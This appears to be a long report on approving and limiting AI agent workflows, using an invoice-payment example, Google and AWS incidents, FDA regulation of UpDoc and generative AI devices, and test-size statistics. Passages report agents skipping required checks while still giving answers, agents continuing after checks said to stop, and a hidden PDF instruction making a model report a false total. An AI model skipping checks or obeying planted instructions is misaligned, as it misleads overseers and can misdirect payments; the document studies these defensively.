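*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how Google applies most of these limits to AI agents that repair its systems. Each agent has its own identity and gets access only when it needs it, instead of using the standing access of the engineer who built it. To run a repair script, the agent must send a request to a separate control program, which does a dry run, confirms that the request relates to an open incident, checks for conflicting actions and limits how fast changes can happen. If the risk looks higher than usual, the program holds the action until a person approves it, even where the agent normally acts alone. Engineers can also pause every agent's actions at once with a "red button".

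The control program applies the same safety rules whether a person or an agent makes the request, and it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The invoice company should set up its limits the same way. An instruction hidden in a PDF might cause the model to report a false total, but it couldn't raise a payment cap that the model has no access to. Keeping the limits out of the model's reach also helps contain an agent that acts outside its task.

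Preconditions need careful wording. Google once configured a storage cluster to leave the first of each machine's 12 disks unused, for speed. A year later, an automated procedure treated the unused disk as proof that the machines held no data and wiped them, though Google had other copies. The invoice program could make a similar mistake if the payment history failed to load and the program treated the empty list as proof that nobody had paid the invoice.

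The daily cap limits the company's loss only if someone notices the problem quickly. Under the certificate, a second clerk reviews a sample of automatic payments each month. With 21 working days in a month, the workflow could pay out just over $1 million before that review. The company could review a smaller sample every week at little extra cost.

Stopping the workflow can also create a backlog. The certificate allows each clerk 60 reviews a day, so if 200 invoices arrive daily and the company has two clerks, the backlog grows by 80 a day. A manager may then feel pressure to restart the workflow before anyone has found the fault. The company should decide in advance who can restart it and which payments can wait.

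Rollback is the weakest of the seven for this workflow, because a company that has paid the wrong supplier may need that supplier's cooperation to get the money back. A delay before payment partly substitutes for it.

### Two outages at Amazon

Two failures at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, show what can happen when a limit is missing. In both, an authorised person or program was carrying out a routine procedure, and no AI model was involved.

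According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, an engineer was investigating a slow billing system for S3, its online storage service, on 28 February 2017. The engineer followed an established playbook and ran a command to remove a few servers, but entered one input incorrectly and removed too many. Some of those servers supported the index that records where S3 keeps every file in the region. Others supported the system that allocates space for new files. Both systems needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years, and S3 took more than four hours to recover. For the first two hours, AWS couldn't update its status page because the page depended on S3.

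The tool had no cap, so it allowed the engineer to remove too much capacity too quickly. AWS changed it to remove capacity more slowly and to block any removal that would take a system below its minimum capacity. A dry run that listed the affected systems might also have exposed the mistake.

The AWS outage of 19–20 October 2025 began in software that manages DNS, which translates the names of online services into network addresses. AWS explains in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* that one program regularly drew up a plan of addresses for DynamoDB, its database service, and three independent copies of another program applied the plans. Before starting, each copy checked once that its plan was newer than the one in use.

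One copy ran into unusual delays after passing this check. While it was delayed, a second copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy then replaced the new plan with its own old plan, and the second copy's clean-up deleted that plan while it was in use. The deletion removed every address for DynamoDB in the region and left the records in a state that blocked later updates, so engineers had to repair them by hand. Customers had trouble reaching the database for almost three hours, and the effects on other services continued into the following afternoon.

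The system lacked a precondition that held at the moment of action. Its check that the plan was newer had gone out of date by the time it acted, and the clean-up apparently didn't check whether a plan was in use before deleting it. The invoice workflow could fail in the same way. Suppose the program confirms at nine o'clock that nobody has paid an invoice, then waits in a queue while a clerk pays it by hand. Unless the program repeats the check immediately before paying, it will pay the supplier a second time.

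AWS switched off this automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, can remove after failed health checks. AWS had added a similar cap to the S3 tool in 2017 and promised then to audit its other tools for such safeguards, so a company evidently can't assume that a limit on one procedure will be applied to the others.

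### A fixed sequence or an agent that plans

In the invoice workflow, the model extracts the data and an ordinary program decides what happens next. The company could instead give an agent the email, the same tools and a written procedure, and let it choose what to look up and when to pay. The agent might resolve cases that the fixed workflow sends to a clerk, such as an invoice that covers parts of two orders, but the company would know less about what it had approved.

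*A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) recounts the argument that fixed stages suit tasks whose structure is stable and known in advance, because they make results less variable, errors easier to trace and costs easier to control. Paying invoices is one such task. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) goes further and argues that a model, however capable, should never choose the next step, because each choice could be wrong and an error becomes more likely as the task gets longer.

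Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi (2026) calculate in *GraphFlow* that if each of ten steps works 90% of the time and failures are independent, the whole task succeeds only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). At 99% a step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. They note that real failures often have a shared cause and that retries can correct some of them, so the true figure may be higher or lower. *Beyond State Machines* (2026) found that agents performed worse on longer telecom procedures. Many companies already limit the number of steps. In a 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, cited in *Compiled AI* (2026), 68% of 306 practitioners let agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

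An agent can also skip steps without affecting the answer. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) ran 15,475 trials of four open-weight models on written business procedures. The model either received the whole procedure at the start or received one step at a time from a server, which released the next step when the model reported that it had finished. On a task of vetting business customers, models given the whole procedure reached 31–49% of their correct answers without running any of the required checks. The strongest of the four did this about as often as the others.

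Grading only the answers would have counted all of these as successes. An invoice agent that never compares bank details will also look reliable as long as every invoice is genuine. It will fail when a criminal sends a convincing invoice with a different account number, which is the fraud that comparing bank details is meant to catch.

Giving models one step at a time raised the share of trials in which they used at least half of the expected tools from 76–95%, depending on the model, to 95–99%. That standard is lenient, and when Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, two of the four models did slightly worse with the step-by-step method. The three more capable models also lost 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points of accuracy, and the method was most harmful in procedures with many branches, where a model needs to look ahead. The tools returned prepared results, so the trials did not include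 real system failures.

Schabert and Peters' measure also did not account for the order in which a model used the tools, so an agent could pass and still pay an invoice before checking it. *AgentLTL* (2026) found that most of the violations in its own tests concerned order. Asking another model to look for such errors may not help much. In *ContractEval*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) planted faults such as skipped checks and wrong branches, and language models acting as judges missed many of them, even when given a record of the agent's actions. In the invoice workflow, the payment program runs the checks itself in a set order, so the model cannot skip them.

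A company can also start with an agent and settle the sequence of steps later. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system for repairing Microsoft's cloud network. An agent investigates each new kind of incident, and a person approves any changes. The system can adopt a mostly fixed playbook after at least ten successful runs with no safety violations, if at least 90% of those runs used the same actions. In that playbook, the model only interprets or classifies information. After 50 more successes and a human review, ordinary code can replace the model. Over eight months, the share of runs that used no model rose from zero to about 45%.

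Malik attaches permission to the playbook and its record, so a more capable model doesn't automatically get more freedom. This is very close to workflow approval. Malik also argues that each step towards fixed code preserves or improves safety, because the code is easier to reproduce and inspect. That seems too strong, since the code that wiped Google's storage cluster was reproducible.

The system also brings the model back automatically when fixed code fails. In one case, the code could no longer read a command's output after a firmware update changed its format, so the model took over until the playbook had succeeded several times in a row. This kept repairs going, but it gave the model a larger role when conditions had changed. The invoice company should send such cases to a clerk unless it has tested the fallback too.

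### What GraphFlow, Agentproof and AZOWL verify

Some of these limits can be checked before a workflow runs or enforced by general-purpose software, and three recent systems do parts of this. None of them tests whether the model read the invoice correctly, so all of them could approve the invoice workflow and still let through a payment in which the model had confused the March order with the April one.

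In GraphFlow, the diagram of a workflow is also the program that runs. Each reusable part is meant to have a contract stating what must be true before and after it runs, and a proof checker would confirm that the part meets its contract and fits with the next one. The proofs cover only diagrams without loops and treat AI outputs, human decisions and outside systems as assumptions. GraphFlow might prove that the invoice program never pays an amount that differs from the order, but not that the amount came from the invoice.

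The proof checking was still in development when Morris and colleagues published. They report a year-long pilot in three clinics in which 97.08% of 8,728 runs finished, but it used an early prototype without the proofs. The completion rate measures only whether the software created an order in the clinic's health records system. At one clinic, where permissions were more complicated, the rate was 88.9%. The pilot therefore supports using diagrams and logs, but it did not test the proofs or the accuracy of AI steps.

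*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that checks a workflow for faults before anyone runs it. The program extracts the steps and connections from workflows built with four common agent toolkits, then looks for faults such as a step that leads nowhere. In one example, an email workflow drafted replies to ordinary messages but had no connection to the step that sends them. Of 18 workflows, five had structural defects and ten had no human check. Xavier and colleagues wrote the workflows themselves and included typical faults on purpose, so these numbers don't indicate how common such faults are in practice.

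Agentproof's basic test for human oversight checks only whether there is a human step in the workflow. A stricter version checks whether every path to a sensitive tool passes through one. The invoice workflow would fail the stricter test because it is designed to pay small invoices without review and the map doesn't account for the $5,000 threshold.

The rules can also be wrong. One of Agentproof's example policies, meant to ensure approval for software deployments, requires the approval step to come after the deployment, so a workflow that deployed software before getting approval would satisfy it. The invoice company should have someone check each formal rule against a few concrete cases, including one the rule should reject.

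*AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications* (Hong, 2026) describes AZOWL, a system that attaches permission to a single task. It separately records who may request the work, which agent currently holds the task and, where policy requires it, which exact action a person has approved. If a clerk approved a $7,200 payment to one account and the account number then changed, the approval would no longer apply. AZOWL makes this check just before the action, the protection that Amazon's DNS software lacked.

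Hong compared AZOWL with an application built on LangGraph, an existing toolkit, in 28 runs with made-up data and simulated outside services. When a delivery address changed after approval, neither system sent anything. The comparison shows that developers can build this limit with existing tools, but not that AZOWL does it better. Hong ran each system only once in each situation and did not test whether the work could finish after a second approval.

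Another of Hong's tests applies directly to payments. The simulated service completed a delivery, but its confirmation never arrived and the program handling the task shut down. After a restart, the program had to find out whether the delivery had happened before trying again. Where the service allowed a lookup, both systems found the original receipt and did not repeat the delivery. Without a lookup, both stopped and left the decision to a person. The invoice workflow should do the same if it can't tell whether the bank has already sent the money.

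## Approving software for one intended use, as in medical devices

Limits on a run can stop a workflow from paying an invoice twice, but they aren't evidence that it does its job well. Makers of medical devices often have to supply such evidence before they sell a product, and what they must supply depends on the product's claimed purpose. The FDA has long applied this principle to software and is now working out how to apply it to generative AI.

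### How purpose makes software a device

Under US law, AI is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). The FDA doesn't usually regulate AI for scheduling, billing or general wellness. Congress also excluded some software that advises health professionals. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendations (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*).

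Two products for people with diabetes show the effect of this rule. In 2024 Dexcom gave its over-the-counter glucose sensors a generative AI feature that analyses users' data and makes wellness recommendations. Dexcom said the feature needed no submission to the FDA, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. The phone app UpDoc tells patients with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. Its maker needed the FDA's permission to sell it, because adjusting insulin is treatment. This difference in requirements would remain even if both products used the same language model.

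The FDA assigns devices to Class I, II or III in order of increasing risk. A company with a Class II device usually submits a 510(k) notification to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. If the FDA agrees, it clears the new device. Most Class III devices instead need evidence that they are safe and effective in their own right.

In UpDoc's clearance letter, FDA (2025) limits its decision to the stated indications for use, which name the patients, their condition and what the device does for them. The company must submit again if it makes a major change to the intended use, or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Otherwise, the device is legally adulterated and misbranded. A 510(k) clearance already has two parts of a workflow certificate, a stated purpose and a rule about which changes void it.

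Software validation has to show that the finished product meets its users' needs and its intended use. Verification is narrower and shows that the software meets its written specification. In the invoice workflow, checking that the program refuses to pay $5,001 without a clerk verifies one requirement. A trial of the whole workflow on real invoices would be validation. A device maker also has to trace requirements back to the intended use, analyse what could go wrong and show that typical users can perform the critical tasks safely.

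### UpDoc's conversation and its dosing rules

The FDA cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025, 85 days after receiving the application. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes UpDoc as a prescription product for adults with type 2 diabetes and warns against using it for type 1.

A clinician first uses a web portal to set up the patient's treatment plan. The plan sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target, the rule for adjusting the dose, and what the patient should do about high or low readings. At home, the patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, either by typing them in or by talking or chatting with the "UpDoc Agent". A cloud application, made up of a "Conversation Service" and a "Clinical Service", calculates the next dose from the clinician's rule.

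The company's own summary, which the FDA published with the letter, describes limits on that calculation. By default, an adjustment can't exceed 20% in either direction. The clinician sets how often the dose may rise, between every 3 days and every 10 days. The dose may fall daily, but repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. These limits work like the caps and stop conditions of a runbook, and the clinician who prescribes UpDoc sets many of them for each patient.

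UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, an earlier insulin calculator from Hygieia. The FDA files both products under a regulation for "predictive pulmonary-function value" calculators, a name that refers to lung tests. The category gives little information about what UpDoc may do, so the indications for use have to define it.

UpDoc supplied usability studies with patients and clinicians, documentation of its software design and testing, and evidence on cybersecurity. It did no clinical testing. That is defensible for the dose calculation because the clinician chooses the rule, an older device does a similar calculation, and software tests can show whether the program follows the rule correctly.

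There is less evidence for the voice conversation, because d-Nav's patients enter their data on a keypad. The FDA concluded from the usability studies that intended users could perform all the critical tasks safely. But its decision summary omits the number of participants and how often the voice interface misrecognized a reading.

Suppose a patient takes 20 units of insulin and has a target range of 80–130 mg/dL. The patient reports readings of about 115, but the app repeatedly records 150. The rule could then raise the dose by as much as 20%, to 24 units, and a second 20% increase three days later would take it to nearly 29, although the patient's glucose was on target at the start. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar. UpDoc can average several readings, which reduces the effect of a single error, and the clinician sets a maximum dose. The patient might also notice the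 wrong number on the screen. But the dosing rule can't correct the mistake because, like the checks in the invoice workflow, it calculates from whatever data it receives.

### What the FDA cleared and what it did not

It is unclear whether the cleared version of UpDoc contains a language model. The FDA's decision summary mentions the Conversation Service but not AI or language models. MedTech Dive describes UpDoc as a company that uses agentic AI to follow up with patients between visits. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites the clearance as proof that a narrow language-model function under a clinician's supervision can get 510(k) clearance. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies obtain such clearances.

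The US health department contradicts that reading. In September 2026 its spokesperson, Grace Davis Jamison, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but not yet a generative AI-enabled one. The cleared Conversation Service may use no generative model, or the FDA may not count a product as generative when fixed rules set the dose and the model only collects data. The confidential application may identify the component, but a hospital relying on the public documents couldn't tell which model, if any, interprets its patients' speech, so a workflow certificate should name any model used for this.

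| Cleared | Not cleared |
|---|---|
| Insulin instructions for adults with type 2 diabetes, on prescription | Use for type 1 diabetes, or sale without a prescription |
| Doses calculated from a clinician's plan | Software that writes the plan or departs from it |
| Conversation as a way to enter data and receive instructions | The conversational component in any other product |
| Logging symptoms and acting on them as the plan directs | Diagnosing or interpreting symptoms |
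| Equivalence to d-Nav | A finding that patients do better with UpDoc than without it |

The FDA also cleared a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists changes that UpDoc can make without a new submission. The decision summary refers to six categories of change but numbers only five, and the company's summary also gives five:

- Default values and clinical definitions, such as the maximum dose a clinician can enter or what counts as a symptom of low blood sugar.
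- Insulin products, such as a newly approved formulation.
- Dosing features, such as counting carbohydrates before a meal.
- The user interface, including languages such as Spanish and Mandarin.
- Ways of entering data, such as a new glucose monitor.

Every change must keep dosing "deterministic" (the same inputs always give the same dose) and must not alter the core clinical decisions. The updated software must pass all its automated tests. Data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly, with no unit conversion errors. In welding terms, the dosing logic is an essential variable, and the plan never allows UpDoc to change it.

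The category for dosing features is hard to reconcile with this because counting carbohydrates adds a new calculation. The company's summary describes the category more narrowly, as more options within the cleared dosing logic.

Adding a language raises a different problem. The plan treats Mandarin as an interface improvement, covering patient instructions and the app's screens. If patients also spoke Mandarin to the app, the Conversation Service would have to recognise numbers in a new language, and testing the dosing logic wouldn't show whether the service had misheard them. UpDoc might catch such errors in the usability checks the plan requires for riskier changes. Under the invoice certificate, however, a new language would be a new input class and require a new test.

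None of the five categories mentions replacing the software behind the Conversation Service. UpDoc would have to assess such a replacement and make a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

### The FDA's risk grid for generative AI

UpDoc's dosing rule made it relatively easy to test. Devices that compose their own advice have no such rule. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on how it might handle these products. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA says the document sets no expectations for evidence in future applications. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

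Formal rules could take years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance followed years later. Meanwhile, the agency made policy case by case, authorising its first change control plans as early as 2020, before Congress had explicitly given it that power.

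The FDA proposes to assess each generative function on a grid with two axes. The first is what the function does, ranging from giving information, to directing the user towards an action, to acting under a professional's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output, ranging from limited to severe.

In the FDA examples that Innolitics reproduces, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid and advice on adjusting long-acting insulin is high, although both only give information. Among software that acts on its own, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

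The FDA would look at what an output does in practice, not only at its wording. According to another law firm's account, Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an instruction less directive. A conversation can also start with general information and drift into telling the patient what to do. The intended user matters because a specialist may spot an error that a patient would miss. The FDA counts needless referrals as a harm, as it does missed emergencies, so a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital wouldn't pass.

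*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to the usual method for medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. More autonomy means less oversight, so a wrong output is more likely to hurt someone. But the activity axis doesn't measure how often the output is wrong. An autonomous function that errs once in a million uses could be safer than an advisory one that errs once in ten. The grid can help in deciding how much evidence to demand, but it can't replace that evidence.

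Covington notes that the FDA has not said how the grid relates to Classes I–III or how much testing each part of the grid would require. A company can work out that its product probably ranks high on the grid without knowing what that would mean for its application.

### Testing the finished device

Device makers have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA thinks the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for this to be practical with generative AI. The agency suggests borrowing from how medicine assesses doctors, who take exams and then work under supervision because nobody can test them on every possible patient.

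The equivalent of the exam would be benchmarking, a set of reusable tests carried out away from patients. The ten elements Innolitics lists from the paper fall into four groups.

| Group | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies; staying within scope when a user tries to manipulate the device; admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge; asking the right follow-up questions; calculations such as dosing by weight; clear communication |
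| Generalisability | Consistent answers to repeated or reworded questions; performance across accents, literacy levels and patient groups |
| Agentic conduct, where relevant | Safe planning; noticing when a tool fails; stopping for a person before an irreversible action |

Some of these tests would suit UpDoc's conversation as well as its calculations. Many countries measure blood glucose in mmol/L instead of mg/dL, so a patient who says "seven" may mean 126 mg/dL. A tester could check how the app handles that answer, and whether it recognizes numbers equally well in different accents.

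The company would set the scoring method and pass mark in advance. The people who judge the answers would have to be independent of both the company and the model's developer, and Innolitics reports that the same would apply to a language model used as a judge. One weakness of public benchmarks is that a model may have seen the questions during training.

A good benchmark score may not predict how a device performs in a clinic, so the FDA would add "clinical confirmation". A company could run the device on past patients' data or in "shadow" mode, where staff record its outputs but don't use them in care. It could also use actors trained to play patients, have clinicians judge the outputs on real cases, or run a prospective study, which follows patients from the start. Not every device would need a prospective study, and the FDA has asked for advice on sample sizes.

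The choice of comparison could decide whether a device passes. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the options include a panel of qualified clinicians, typical clinical performance and the care patients would get without the device. If a specialist's opinion takes three months to arrive, software that performs worse than the specialist may still be better for patients than waiting. The FDA also recognises that a test may sometimes need to cover the person and the AI working together, which is how workflow approval treats a human check.

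Benchmarking would apply to the final device as patients or clinicians would use it. Wilson Sonsini explains that a good score for the foundation model, the general-purpose model on which a company builds the device, would probably not be enough, because prompts, retrieved documents, safeguards and the interface also affect the result.

Lenz argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are largely verification and validation under new names. Lenz also points out that acceptance criteria should come from the device's design requirements, but the FDA doesn't discuss how to write those requirements for a product whose outputs vary. UpDoc could require one correct dose for each set of inputs. A chatbot that answers questions about chest pain has many acceptable answers, so its maker has to define what makes an answer unacceptable before benchmarking it. This omission matters more than the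 new vocabulary because a dangerous device can pass a test with poorly chosen criteria.

### A file on the model that approves nothing

A company that builds on someone else's foundation model may know little about how the developer trained it or where it fails. The FDA is therefore considering a "Foundation Model Device Master File". The developer could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about the model, and device makers could refer to it in their applications with the developer's permission. In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the idea to the FDA's arrangement for drug ingredients, in which the maker of a gel capsule can tell the agency what the capsule contains without telling the drug company.

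According to Hall Render, a file might include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, results for different patient groups and commitments about updates. Filing it would not authorise the model for any medical use. Each device maker would still have to show that its product is safe and effective for its intended use.

The proposal divides the work sensibly. If 40 devices used the same model, the FDA could read one description of its weaknesses instead of 40 incomplete ones, and still judge each device separately. But the device maker might never see the file. The FDA could know that a model often misreads decimal points while the company responsible for the insulin app doesn't know to test for it. The model's developer could prevent this by giving device makers a list of known failures and reserving only trade secrets for the FDA.

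Participation is also uncertain. Innolitics reports that the FDA recognises that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. A developer with many medical customers might take part to win their business, while one that earns little from medicine has less reason to.

Even a detailed file would go out of date when the developer updated the model. The FDA has asked how device makers should detect such updates. For changes in general, it is considering options from a record in the company's own quality system to advance authorisation, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

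### Disagreement over the proposals

The consultation closed on 19 October 2026. The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but objects to several ways the FDA might use them. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers and foundation model developers, doesn't want the grid to unofficially replace the legal classes. It also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around the boundaries instead of the risk. For example, a company might reword an instruction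 as information to avoid a stricter category. Judging outputs by their effect, as the FDA does, would make that harder, but the Chamber is right that reviewers need worked examples to apply this approach consistently.

The Chamber also says that the FDA shouldn't presume a function is riskier just because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a later appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. A clinician will see the first tool's information before anyone acts on it, so the contrast is sound and fits the FDA's concern that patients often can't check an output.

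The Chamber wants the FDA to test defined tasks under the intended use rather than general "competency", a term that could imply that a device has human-like ability. The disagreement is partly about wording, since the FDA also says that testing would depend on the intended use, but it affects how the tests would work. Innolitics welcomes a common exam because reviewers could compare scores across products. However, a common exam would also reward broad medical knowledge that a narrow device may not need, and could miss the one task that matters. An insulin app could score well on cardiology and still transcribe a spoken "fifteen" as "fifty". A common exam is useful for finding general weaknesses, but the pass mark for approval should come from tests of the particular task.

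Views also differ on when companies should produce the evidence. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch covers one model version and one group of patients, and that its cost can bankrupt a small company. Lenz points out that existing guidance already allows a similar trade in some cases, but that the FDA has been reluctant to make it in practice. That caution seems reasonable for a product like UpDoc, since monitoring would detect a dosing error only after patients had received the wrong dose. Accepting more uncertainty before sale is easier to defend for a tool whose errors a clinician can catch and reverse.

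Industry groups have resisted some monitoring duties before. MedTech Dive reported that AdvaMed, the device makers' association, opposed uniform new requirements in comments to an earlier FDA consultation and said existing quality rules already provided robust mechanisms. After a 2024 advisory meeting, AdvaMed argued that the FDA's current powers were enough for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to authorisation (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

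Some critics think regulating by intended use leaves too much out. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that chatbots need more oversight whether or not companies market them for health. The publication cites a study in which nearly a quarter of language-model users said they had used one for mental health. A general chatbot's developer can avoid device rules by claiming no medical purpose, while a company that openly offers the same help has to prove its product works. Workflow approval has the same limit because it covers only those who apply.

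### A pilot without authorisation

The FDA already lets some generative AI products reach patients under a pilot called Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO). Participating companies collect data from real use and are exempt from authorisation before sale, MedTech Dive reported in September 2026. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

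Limbic has more published evidence than UpDoc's clearance required. Innolitics counts seven peer-reviewed papers, including a randomised, double-blind evaluation of its therapy agents in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. The evidence the FDA reviewed before admitting Limbic is not public. The FDA has also given "breakthrough" status to a few generative tools, including software that drafts radiology reports, but this status is not authorisation either. A hospital therefore can't treat the FDA's involvement as proof that one of these products works for its own patients, and would have to test that itself.

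## How much testing supports an approval

An organisation that tests its own workflow must decide how many cases are enough. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, found no widely accepted standard for AI agents, so developers rely on their judgement for each project. Statistics can answer part of the question, because the number of cases tested determines how high the true error rate could plausibly be, given the result.

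### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the invoice company runs its workflow on n past invoices and finds no harmful errors, meaning wrong payments that would have gone out without review. If the workflow makes such an error on a share p of invoices and the cases are independent, the chance that all n come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to rule out every p that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate left solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so

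p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a workflow passes all n independent test cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n when n is more than a few dozen, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who formalised it in 1983.

After 600 clean invoices, the upper limit on the harmful error rate is 0.5%, so the workflow might still make 50 such errors in every 10,000 payments. Those errors would cost at most $2,000 on $40 invoices but could cost $250,000 on $5,000 invoices. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the company needs 2,995 clean invoices.

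A test like this can also reject a good workflow. One with a true error rate of 0.1% has only a 55% chance of completing 600 cases without an error. The company could instead allow one error in about 950 cases. This rule supports the same 0.5% limit and gives the good workflow about a 75% chance of passing. But the company must choose its rule before the test starts. If it restarted the count after each error, even a poor workflow would eventually produce 600 clean cases in a row.

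Some errors are common enough that the company should estimate their rate instead of hoping to see none. For example, the model may misread some invoice totals that the comparison with the order then catches. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the required number of cases as n ≥ (z/d)²p̂, where p̂ is the observed error rate, d is the margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Measuring a misreading rate of 2% to within half a percentage point would take about 3,070 invoices. The workflow passes if the observed rate is below the permitted rate by more than the margin of error.

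In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI (2026) show why that margin matters. They tested 16 AI systems on a workflow that audits hospital records, with questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The system states its confidence in each answer, and a clinician reviews the less confident ones. They used 375 cases to set the confidence threshold and another 375 to test the result against a target of 76% correct. The workflow using the model GLM-5.2 scored 76.2% but failed, because its true rate could plausibly have been as low as 72.5%. The other 15 passed, one of them only by sending every case to a clinician.

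These results assume that clinicians get 90% of the reviewed cases right, a rate that Chatrath and colleagues did not measure. The invoice company can avoid such an assumption by including its clerks in the test.

### Which cases count

The formula requires the number of independent cases, which is easy to overcount. Chatrath and colleagues treat repeated runs of one case as a single case and group cases that share a patient or customer. Invoices from one supplier usually share a layout, so the workflow may read either all of them correctly or none. If this were true for every supplier, 600 invoices from 60 suppliers would count as only 60 cases, and the limit would be about 5% instead of 0.5%.

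The cases also have to be a random sample of what the workflow will receive. Planted duplicates and false totals belong in a separate test because the company decides how many to include. That test can be much smaller, since a duplicate invoice with one altered digit tests the duplicate check better than hundreds of ordinary invoices. In an illustration by Kaur, an attack works on 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the attack fails once, that is as strong evidence that the system is safe as about 4,400 clean ordinary prompts would be that a harm occurs once in 2,000 prompts rather than once in 1,000. Kaur works at a security company's research lab and chose the numbers to make the point, but the reasoning is sound.

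Someone should check the reference answers too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service test, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. If the company's clerks made the wrong decision on 1% of past invoices, agreement with their decisions can't show that the workflow's error rate is below 0.1%.

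After a failed test, the company may edit the prompt to fix the errors it found. Rerunning the same 600 invoices would show little more than that it had fixed those errors. Chatrath and colleagues require fresh cases after any change made in response to the results, so the company should collect enough invoices for more than one test.

### Testing steps separately

Testing each step once and multiplying the success rates, as in the earlier ten-step example, gives the workflow's success rate only if the steps fail independently. For five steps at 99%, the result is 95.1% (0.99^5). But the workflow would succeed on 99% of invoices if all five steps fail on the same blurred scans, and on 95% if no two steps fail on the same invoice.

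Shared failures do little harm in a chain like this, but they can defeat a backup check. Suppose a model misreads 1% of totals, and a second model checking its work catches 90% of planted errors. If the second model does equally well on real errors, only 0.1% of totals will still be wrong after the check. But if it misreads the same blurred digits in the same way, nearly the full 1% could get through.

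A later step can also hide an error. The company might add a clean-up step that replaces an unknown order number with the closest open order. This step could pass its own test on suppliers' typing mistakes. But when the model misreads an order number, the clean-up could hide a mismatch that a clerk would have seen and make the payment look correct.

Even when each step works, a workflow can fail if the model ignores the result of a check. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 97 tasks in industrial data analysis, in which an early check determines whether a later analysis is valid. For example, if a measuring gauge is unreliable, the agent shouldn't analyse its readings. The agents chose correctly 92% of the time when they should have continued, but only 19% of the time when they should have stopped or taken another route. In 272 of the cases where they should have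 stopped or taken another route, the agent correctly reported the result of the check, but it still took the wrong route in 201 of them. The check and the analysis might both have passed if they had been tested separately.

Peng and colleagues scored the agents strictly, counting a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent left the result out of its report. Experts who reviewed a sample of the reports estimated that the agents relied on invalid evidence in 47% of these decisions (range 31–61%). Telling the agents they were allowed to stop helped some of them, but 12 of the 13 still chose correctly less than half the time when they should not have continued. The invoice workflow avoids this problem because an ordinary program acts on the checks.

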